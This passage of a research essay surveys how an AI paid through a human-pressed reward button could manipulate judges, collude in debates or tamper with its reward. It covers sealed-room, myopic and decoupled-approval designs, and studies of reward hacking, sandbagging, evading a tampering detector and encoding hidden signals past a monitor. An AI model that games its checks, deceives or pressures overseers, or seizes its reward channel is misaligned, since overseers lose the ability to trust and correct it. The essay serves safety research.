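The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The AI moved their opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most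 persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

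Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more. Participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, while talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

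Unlike these participants, judges have the job of being right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closer to their situation. In that study, people took an online quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human argued for a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, and quiz-takers got fewer questions right when it argued for wrong answers. Its influence weakened over repeated conversations, while the humans' did not.

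Akbulut and colleagues tested financial decisions as part of a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Those who had talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro were more likely to change which fund they favored and stake the bonus than those who had read cards arguing for the same fund. In conversations about public policy, the researchers also counted tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model used these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. But using them more did not consistently make the model more successful, so counting them is a poor way to tell whether the people giving the reward are at risk of manipulation.

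### From survey participants to a judge with a button

These experiments don't show how easily an AI could manipulate trained judges. The experts did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were online volunteers. Participants in the political experiments moved a slider, lost nothing by moving it and had no duty to resist. A judge has a standard to apply, an audit to read and colleagues to consult, and knows that the AI may try to manipulate the decision. A ten-point shift in a survey therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance that a judge will press the button.

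Suppose a judge presses the button only when at least 90% confident that the AI has done nothing wrong, and the AI can raise that confidence by 14 percentage points. A judge who starts at 50% would still refuse at 64%, but one who starts at 80% would reach 94% and press the button. Persuasion of this strength matters mostly in doubtful cases, and a standard as vague as "funny business" will produce many of them.

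In other ways, the experiments probably understate the danger. Most conversations lasted minutes, the models could not threaten anyone, and they were much less capable than an AI that could earn $1 billion unaided. Such an AI might also be able to choose which judge to approach and when, in which case the average effect on thousands of people would matter less than the effect on the most susceptible judge at a bad moment.

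### What protects a judge, and what it costs

Adding judges and requiring M of N keyholders to approve makes it harder to bribe or threaten enough of them. This protects less well against deception, because one false report can reach every judge. Even if the judges' mistakes were independent, a majority vote would help only when each judge was usually right. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers on the reading task before the model was trained and 65.1% afterward. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three such judges would accept about 37% before training and about 72% afterward.

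Requiring all three to approve would reduce that 72% to about 28%, but it would also leave more good work unrewarded.

Developers can also limit contact between the AI and the judges. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so a judge who reads a report should be safer than one who chats with the AI. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, so that it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost instantly. The AI was then no more persuasive than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but it and the debaters each still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

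The drawback of short messages is that they leave little room to explain complicated work. An AI that runs a business can also reach the judges through employees, customers or journalists. Sealing a judge in a room with the AI would close those routes, but the judge would have nobody to turn to if the AI threatened them.

Delay gives problems time to surface, and it also weakens persuasion. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so waiting a few weeks would weaken persuasion much less than waiting a year. The AI must also be unable to renew its influence during the wait. Since a false belief about the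 accounts may not fade by itself, judges would need to look at the evidence again before giving the reward.

Judgement can be blind, meaning that the AI doesn't know who will judge its work. Williams and colleagues think this makes paid raters harder to exploit than ordinary users, because the model can't adapt to an individual it knows nothing about. It can still exploit weaknesses that most people share. The models in Wen and colleagues' study misled judges they knew nothing about, and in the political experiments, tailoring arguments to individuals added very little to their persuasiveness. Secrecy is probably more valuable against threats and bribes, since the AI has to know whom to threaten or bribe. But the judges' identities would be hard to keep secret for a year from an AI that could hire investigators.

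Other people can watch over the judges by looking for unexplained income, offering a safe way to report threats and comparing recent decisions with earlier ones. To make that comparison possible, the judges should write down their standard, with examples, before the AI starts work. Byrnes's developers could do this and still keep their discretion, as long as they had to explain any departure from the standard to someone who has no contact with the AI. These safeguards make it slower to correct a standard that was wrong from the start, and the checkers become targets of manipulation too.

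Judges also need a secure record of their decisions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between pieces of text and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. An AI that could alter the judges' notes might therefore persuade them that they had always held a more lenient view.

Screening the AI's messages with software is cheaper than employing more people, but it can teach the AI to manipulate more subtly. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to lie to users, saying it had booked a ticket when the booking system had failed. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, which also avoided a bad rating and was harder to recognise as manipulation.

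### Debate between two AIs

People who can't assess an alignment plan might still follow an argument about it. In a debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AIs more capable than their judges, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

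Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this by asking 507 people questions about unfamiliar science and technology, each with two possible answers. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single copy that argued for one answer, right or wrong, made no significant difference.

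The judges still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time. Combined votes from several judges were more accurate, rising from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. A panel should therefore record each judge's vote separately, and has little to gain from trying to reach agreement.

Style can still sway the judge of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with a known culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, faulty logic, extra length or a strong first impression. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using these tricks, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical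 attempt might have less effect. However, training an AI to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

Training can use debate to produce the reward itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic, with a weaker AI as judge. If the solver received a reward of r, between 0 and 1, the critic received 1 − r. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy reached 72.6%, then fell as it learned to fool the judge and its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

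The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit kept the contest fair but left less room for complicated objections, which a debate about an alignment plan would often require. A stronger debater also makes the judge's job harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four supervision methods, but all four became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger.

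Byrnes is more interested than he used to be in combining debate with a reward button, but he still expects the debaters to cooperate to seize the buttons, since both would gain. Rewards of r and 1 − r make them rivals only while they keep to the debate. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the debaters are evenly matched, and a successful seizure would give each of them 1 every time. Keeping to the debate then earns each an average of 0.5. If a failed seizure leaves them with nothing, both prefer to attempt one when its chance of success exceeds 50%.

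Rewarding the loser too would make seizure less attractive. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.8, honest debate yields 0.9 on average, so seizure is the better option only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed. But the debaters then have less to gain from winning, and may put less effort into finding each other's mistakes.

The developers could also reward a debater for exposing a plot. An AI that cares only about its next reward would do better to take that certain reward than to risk trying to seize the reward channel. An AI that wants as many rewards as possible over time would have to weigh that one reward against the many it could get by seizing the channel, and it may expect a copy of itself to stay silent for the same reason. Rewarding accusations would also encourage false ones, which the human judge would have to identify.

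A human judge doesn't share the debaters' interest in seizing the reward buttons, but depends on each debater to point out the other's tricks. Neither debater has a reason to expose a trick that helps them both. Byrnes thinks it would be easier to persuade someone to let an AI onto the internet than to solve alignment and explain the solution. Two debaters could disagree about every detail of an alignment plan and still agree that they need internet access to test it.

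## Designing the agent so that seizing the reward gains it nothing

Locks, divided keys and well-protected judges all defend against an AI that would seize its reward if it could. Designers can also try to build an agent that would gain nothing from seizing it. Gaps in security would then matter less, because the agent would have no reason to look for them. Researchers have worked out several such designs, but each removes the motive for only some attacks and limits the work the agent can do.

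### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), an agent that tries to maximize only the reward within the current episode. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode cannot start until an operator is inside and the door has locked again.

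If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0, then at step j BoMAI chooses the actions that maximize

E[r(j) + r(j + 1) + … + r(m − 1)]

where r(j) is the reward at step j and E is the expected value according to BoMAI's model of the world. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum, so BoMAI would not give up anything now to increase them.

The argument for BoMAI's safety is that nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode is over and the operator has given all its rewards. An accomplice, a second button or an escaped copy would come too late to increase the agent's total reward for the episode. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious" because it gains nothing from power outside the room.

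The design needs both myopia and the sealed room. A myopic agent in an open room could pay someone to break in before the episode ended. If the agent cared about later episodes, it could persuade the operator, even from a sealed room, to do something outside that would increase its reward in those episodes.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn more from them, and the probability falls towards zero as BoMAI learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more. But the proof requires BoMAI to consider a vast range of explanations of its world, including the true one, so nobody could run it on a real computer. They offer BoMAI as a theoretical model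 for practical systems that do not exist yet.

A practical version could write a proof, suggest a medical treatment or propose a research project. It could also write a business plan but not run the business, and the operator would have to reward the plan before anyone tried it.

### What "sealed" has to mean

The room has to contain information as well as people and network traffic. If the operator could tap a message on the wall, someone outside could act on it before the episode ended. Cohen and colleagues therefore sketch a room that would block every known way for information to get out.

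The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds it, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals). The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. There is no keyboard, so the operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass.

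If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. To leave, the operator blocks a particular laser, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets air into the vacuums and unlocks the doors.

Sound is the hardest problem because the glass box needs a solid support, which carries vibrations. The proposed support would cancel most vibrations and mask the rest with random noise. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether a detector outside could track the operator by the subatomic particles that a human body absorbs. They conclude that neutrinos are no threat, since a person stops only about one every few years, and that a layer of lead could block muons.

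They think a nation or a large company could afford such a room. The room would only limit how many bits could leak during an episode, and that limit depends on assumptions about physics. A real agent might not need so much protection, since exploiting the faintest of these signals would take an accomplice with very unusual equipment. But an offline computer in a locked office is much less isolated than the room the safety argument assumes. A developer who relies on sealed episodes should be able to say how much information could escape, and by what route.

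### The number in the memory cell

Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in the short argument for safety. The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and someone could change that number after the door opens. BoMAI might believe that the later number is its real reward. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the number. Myopia would not prevent this, because BoMAI would regard the altered number as its reward for the current episode.

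As with the box and the camera, BoMAI's experience cannot show which number counts if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

The proposed remedy is to make the dangerous belief unlikely from the start. BoMAI represents each possible explanation of its experience as a world-model, a program that predicts what it will observe and what rewards it will get. A world-model can use only ℓ cells of memory for its calculations during an episode, but it has unlimited memory between episodes. Before BoMAI has any evidence, it gives each world-model a probability proportional to

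β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β penalizes the use of memory more heavily.

A world-model that treats the operator's reward as final can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and compute what happened there afterwards, when memory is unlimited. A world-model in which later tampering affects the reward has to predict outside events while the episode is still running, which should take more memory cells. If it needs 20 more and β is 0.5, its prior probability is about a million times lower (0.5²⁰). Both world-models fit BoMAI's past experience equally well, so the evidence does not change this ratio. BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model, so it would ignore the possibility of tampering.

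Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption. According to this assumption, any world-model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. It follows that, as β approaches 0,

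P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always uses a benign world-model) → 1

The proof uses two long-run results. BoMAI's chosen world-model becomes arbitrarily accurate, and if the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI probably stops choosing world-models that need more memory than the true one. An accurate world-model that was not benign would need more memory than the true one, so BoMAI probably stops choosing such models.

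The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten successful programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that tasks with more variables tended to need larger neural networks. The program for a task with two variables used a layer of 20 units, and one for a task with 24 variables used 400. But different people wrote these programs, and the program for a harder version of the 24-variable task used 1,600 units. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the comparison shows the assumption can be tested.

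The assumption is also open to doubt because an accurate model of the room has to include the operator, whose plans and knowledge extend well beyond the room. A rough forecast of what the operator will do after leaving might need very little extra memory, and a world-model could free up that memory by simulating the room slightly less precisely. The assumption holds only if a world-model cannot save memory this way and remain highly accurate.

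### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes BoMAI's eventual behaviour and gives no number of episodes after which the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should be safe earlier, because it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, which the mentor could demonstrate repeatedly. It would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but less so for a language model, which has already learned a great deal about the world from text.

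The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If BoMAI could write to its own reward memory during an episode, it would have a strong incentive to do so. Cohen and colleagues propose running it on a formally verified operating system, one whose code has been mathematically proved to meet its specification. The design removes the motive to steal the button from outside, build a substitute or send out copies, but the code and memory still have to be secure.

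BoMAI also still has an incentive to manipulate the operator, because it gains from any answer that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because developers could correct wrong answers by trial and error. For instance, if one proposal was wrong, a better-informed team could ask for the strongest objections to the next one. That works when people discover the mistake in time, but they may not if it is in a plan for aligning a more powerful AI.

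"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" considers whether its proposed agent, BoMAI, could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside their sealed room unless it got a high reward. Since BoMAI does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. The paper argues that BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. It also argues that threatening a global catastrophe would probably not be BoMAI's most believable option. But the threat only has to work until the operator types in the reward, and a frightened operator might not realize in time that doing nothing would defeat it.

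In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) suggest two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. One puts two debating AIs in the room with the operator and makes both lose if the door opens early, so neither could gain from a joint plan that depended on outside help.

The other variant replaces the reward with a test of whether BoMAI's text improves the operator's forecasts. After reading the text, the operator enters a probability c that some event will happen. The score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. Suppose the true chance is 90%. Raising the operator's estimate from 60% to 90% improves the expected score from −0.55 to −0.33, but raising it further to 99% lowers the score to −0.47, so BoMAI is penalized for exaggerating. The method needs questions whose answers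 will eventually be known, and it still needs the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that without the room, the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

A sealed room limits what the agent can affect. Everitt and colleagues analyse a design that leaves the agent free to act in the world but changes how it compares plans. An ordinary agent that can rewrite its reward function counts the rewards that the rewritten version would give. In current-reward-function optimization, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent judges every future situation by the reward function it has now. If the present step is k, the two agents maximize different sums over future steps t:

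ordinary agent: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

current-reward-function agent: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that step.

The grid has two rocks and one diamond. Its settings mistakenly give +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The table shows the reward per step once everything is in place.

| Plan | Judged by the settings at the time | Judged by today's settings |
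|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone and push in both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Make diamonds count as +1, then push in the rocks and the diamond | 3 | 1 |

An ordinary agent changes the settings because doing so raises its reward from 2 to 3, but an agent that uses today's settings to evaluate the change leaves them alone because the change would lower its reward from 2 to 1.

The agent might still resist correction. Visiting the user would correct its settings and lead it to collect the diamond, which its current settings count as a loss. An agent that foresees this avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would follow its current settings forever, even though it will adopt any new ones. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, whose square is on its direct route. It crosses that square, gets the corrected settings and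 collects the diamond as intended.

An agent that ignores future changes to its settings will not protect them from an accident or a hacker. It may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. The design also fails if changing the settings is useful for some other reason. An agent might alter its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

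For an AI with a reward button, this design removes the motive to alter the reward program but does not protect the button or the people who press it. A program that gives 10 points for a press will also give 10 points for an imagined future in which a robot or a terrified employee presses the button. The grid has the same weakness, because the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

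Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its camera input. An agent that has taped up a picture of a diamond knows that no diamond is there. The reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and for a reward button it would have to recognise whether a person had pressed the button freely and with accurate information. That is much harder to program than counting presses. This approach would also remove one of the button's advantages, that people can look at the finished work and decide for themselves.

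### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues accept that the agent may be able to corrupt its feedback and try to stop training from reinforcing the corruption. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, including its later consequences. Because the rating covers those consequences, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step.

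At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to any rating that arrives during that step. If the agent always asks about the action it carries out, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so it learns to tamper. If it draws the two actions separately and tampers with probability p, the average ratings are

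working: 1 + 10p

tampering: 0 + 10p

Working stays ahead by exactly 1, however often the agent tampers. The false points still arrive, but they are added equally to both actions.

The proof that decoupled approval works requires tampering to change every rating by the same amount. Persuasion can easily break this condition. Suppose the agent tampers by convincing the supervisor that tampering is a good idea, which adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 1 for working and 10p for tampering, so once p exceeds 10%, training encourages the agent to tamper more. Decoupled approval therefore helps against an agent that would inflate all its ratings by interfering with the rating system, but much less against one that can change what people approve of.

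Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a set of simulated 3D tasks that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulations send the reward to the agent through a channel it cannot alter. REALab stores the reward in the simulated world as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block affects only the next reading, while moving the other affects all later ones.

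In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as involving tampering if the agent's feedback was ever wrong by more than 10. They tried two standard kinds of algorithm: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

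| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score in apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

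The agent with ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure channel gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Making the agents myopic accounted for much of the improvement. A myopic agent that asked about its own actions gathered apples as intended and moved a block only when it was already next to one, since it had no reason to make a detour. Decoupling the question from the action removed most of this remaining tampering.

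The tampering detector performed badly even though it had caught every case of tampering by a different agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did not depend on recognising tampering, which is an advantage when nobody knows what form an attack will take.

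A human supervisor would have a harder job than the one in the experiment, where approvals came from a network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true score. A person would have to rate actions without seeing their results. In the $1 billion example, the developers would have to judge each proposed business decision in advance, and the AI might carry out a different decision from the one they rated.

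### Rewarding one step at a time

Language models increasingly carry out long tasks, and an early step can affect how people or programs judge a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. After each step, the agent receives

r = r_now + r_approval

where r_now is any immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Training makes the agent maximize this sum for the current step alone. In ordinary training, a step also gets credit for the rewards that come after it.

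MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designers would object to if they understood it, and it is multi-step if it requires more than one action. For example, an agent might hire an accomplice who later steals the reward button. Ordinary training would reinforce the hiring once the theft had produced a reward. Under MONA, the hiring earns a reward only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

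Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary training. In each, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple to be useful. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

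The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then approve or reject the loan using only the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with identical figures had "very little disposable income". The monitor rarely flagged this, and the model's decisions became more accurate than was possible without information about nationality. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application did not change them.

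It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used hints. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the third experiment, the agent moved around a simple grid, earning 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and losing 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. If the agent blocked the camera with one of the two boxes, it could score with both, and the second point covered the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended, whereas agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, a fully myopic agent did the task less reliably. An agent that looked a few steps further ahead could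 still do it without blocking the camera, but developers working on a real task would not know in advance how far ahead an agent could safely look.

MONA removes the motive for attacks that need preparation, such as gathering money, recruiting helpers or sending out a copy of itself to gain power for later. It doesn't protect against an attack that pays off in one step, so if a single command can overwrite the reward memory, a MONA agent has a reason to use it. The approval agents in REALab that asked about their own actions behaved this way when they passed a block. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think its current action will turn out well, so the people who approve each step need as much protection from manipulation as before.

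Developers can choose how much counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Longer steps require fewer approvals but give the agent more room to do harm within each one.

The proof covers only the incentives that MONA training creates. An agent may have picked up longer-term aims elsewhere, for instance from its earlier training on text, and MONA would not remove them.

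The overseer's foresight also limits how good the agent can become. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that top players took for a blunder until they saw how well it worked. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. An agent trained with MONA could still surpass human performance, since people can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to save MONA for much more capable ones.

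Developers lose MONA's protection if they try to improve the approvals by letting the overseer see the results first. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications by passing each rewritten text to a fixed copy of the model and basing the approval on whether the copy's decision was correct. The model being trained soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints now increased its reward for the first step. Similarly, if the developers of Byrnes's AI press the button because $1 billion has arrived in the bank, the AI again has a reason to prefer whatever brings in the money, including methods that nobody would have approved in advance. To keep MONA's protection, they would have to give up the bank withdrawal as the test of success.

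## Checking the assumption against what trained models do

Researchers can test some of these arguments by giving trained models a chance to tamper with their reward and seeing whether they do. If a model tampers, it evidently had both the inclination and the skill, at least in that setting. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret.

### When a model leaves its reward alone

A model may fail to tamper because it doesn't want to, doesn't know how, had no opportunity, or suspected a test.

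| Why the model did not tamper | Support for the security assumption | How testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| No wish | None, because the channel may still be easy to attack | Tell the model to attack the channel and reward it for succeeding |
| No ability | Good, but only for this model with these tools and this much time | Allow more time, better tools and help from copies |
| No opportunity | Good, but only if the real channel has the same defences | Plant a known weakness and see whether the model uses it |
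| Awareness of the test | None, because the model may behave differently elsewhere | Compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary work |

Telling the model to attack rules out the first explanation, but the model could still fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The number of attempts also limits what a test can show. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. A hundred failed attempts therefore rule out only success rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures.

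A log with no violations also doesn't show that an agent did the task as intended. *BenchShield* (2026) proposes software that checks whether an agent crossed the boundaries of its test, but notes that an agent can stay within them and still exploit a weak criterion for success. For example, a broken program that passes careless tests leaves the same log as one that works.

### Early experiments with reward code

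In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment on reward tampering, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks whose scoring became easier and easier to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models went on to rewrite their own reward function in less than 1% of trials, without having been trained to do so. Neither retraining them to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

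These models extended what they had learned from milder cheating to a kind they had never practised. This weakens one reason for optimism, which is that a purely trial-and-error learner has to stumble on a theft before training can reinforce it. A small test could easily have missed this behaviour. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 trials would have had only about a 10% chance of revealing at least one case.

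However, the researchers designed the curriculum to teach gaming and left the reward code accessible to the models. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same effect, or whether the models could have got past any serious defence.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines a reward channel with no defences. The model grades its own answers between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. If its answers deserve 0.7 on average, honest grading gives an average reward of 0.7, while always writing 1 gives a reward of 1, even for nonsense. The experiments found the expected grade inflation. Tampering here takes no skill, so even a model too weak to attack a guarded channel can learn to do it.

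### Grid puzzles for language models

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles that researchers published in 2017 to study unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine of them into text tasks. They tested four language models over 100 episodes each, using five random seeds. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal, to make the models less likely to recognise a familiar safety test.

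In the puzzle about tampering, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that are actually watered.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
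| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models received more reward than their watering warranted. But none came close to the maximum of about 55, so they did not exploit the bucket consistently. They also had no information about what the designers wanted, which makes it hard to call their behaviour deliberate tampering.

Çağatan and Zhao tested how much the missing instructions mattered in another puzzle, where a boat should complete laps but can earn reward by moving back and forth over one tile. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, so unclear instructions explain only part of the problem.

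In a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.27, close to the maximum, by mistake. Its written reasoning showed that it took the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. From the score alone, the model would have appeared to accept interruption, but it had not understood that it was being interrupted. Testers therefore need to confirm that a model understands an opportunity before they give it credit for declining it.

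The researchers also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. In one, a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. Partway through training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. There was no such gap before training, when the models did badly on both measures. Prompts encouraging exploration delayed the models' use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

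These runs are evidence that training on a flawed reward can teach a model to exploit the flaw, but not that it can teach a model to tamper, because the tomato puzzle was not among the four.

### Agents that edit their own scoring software

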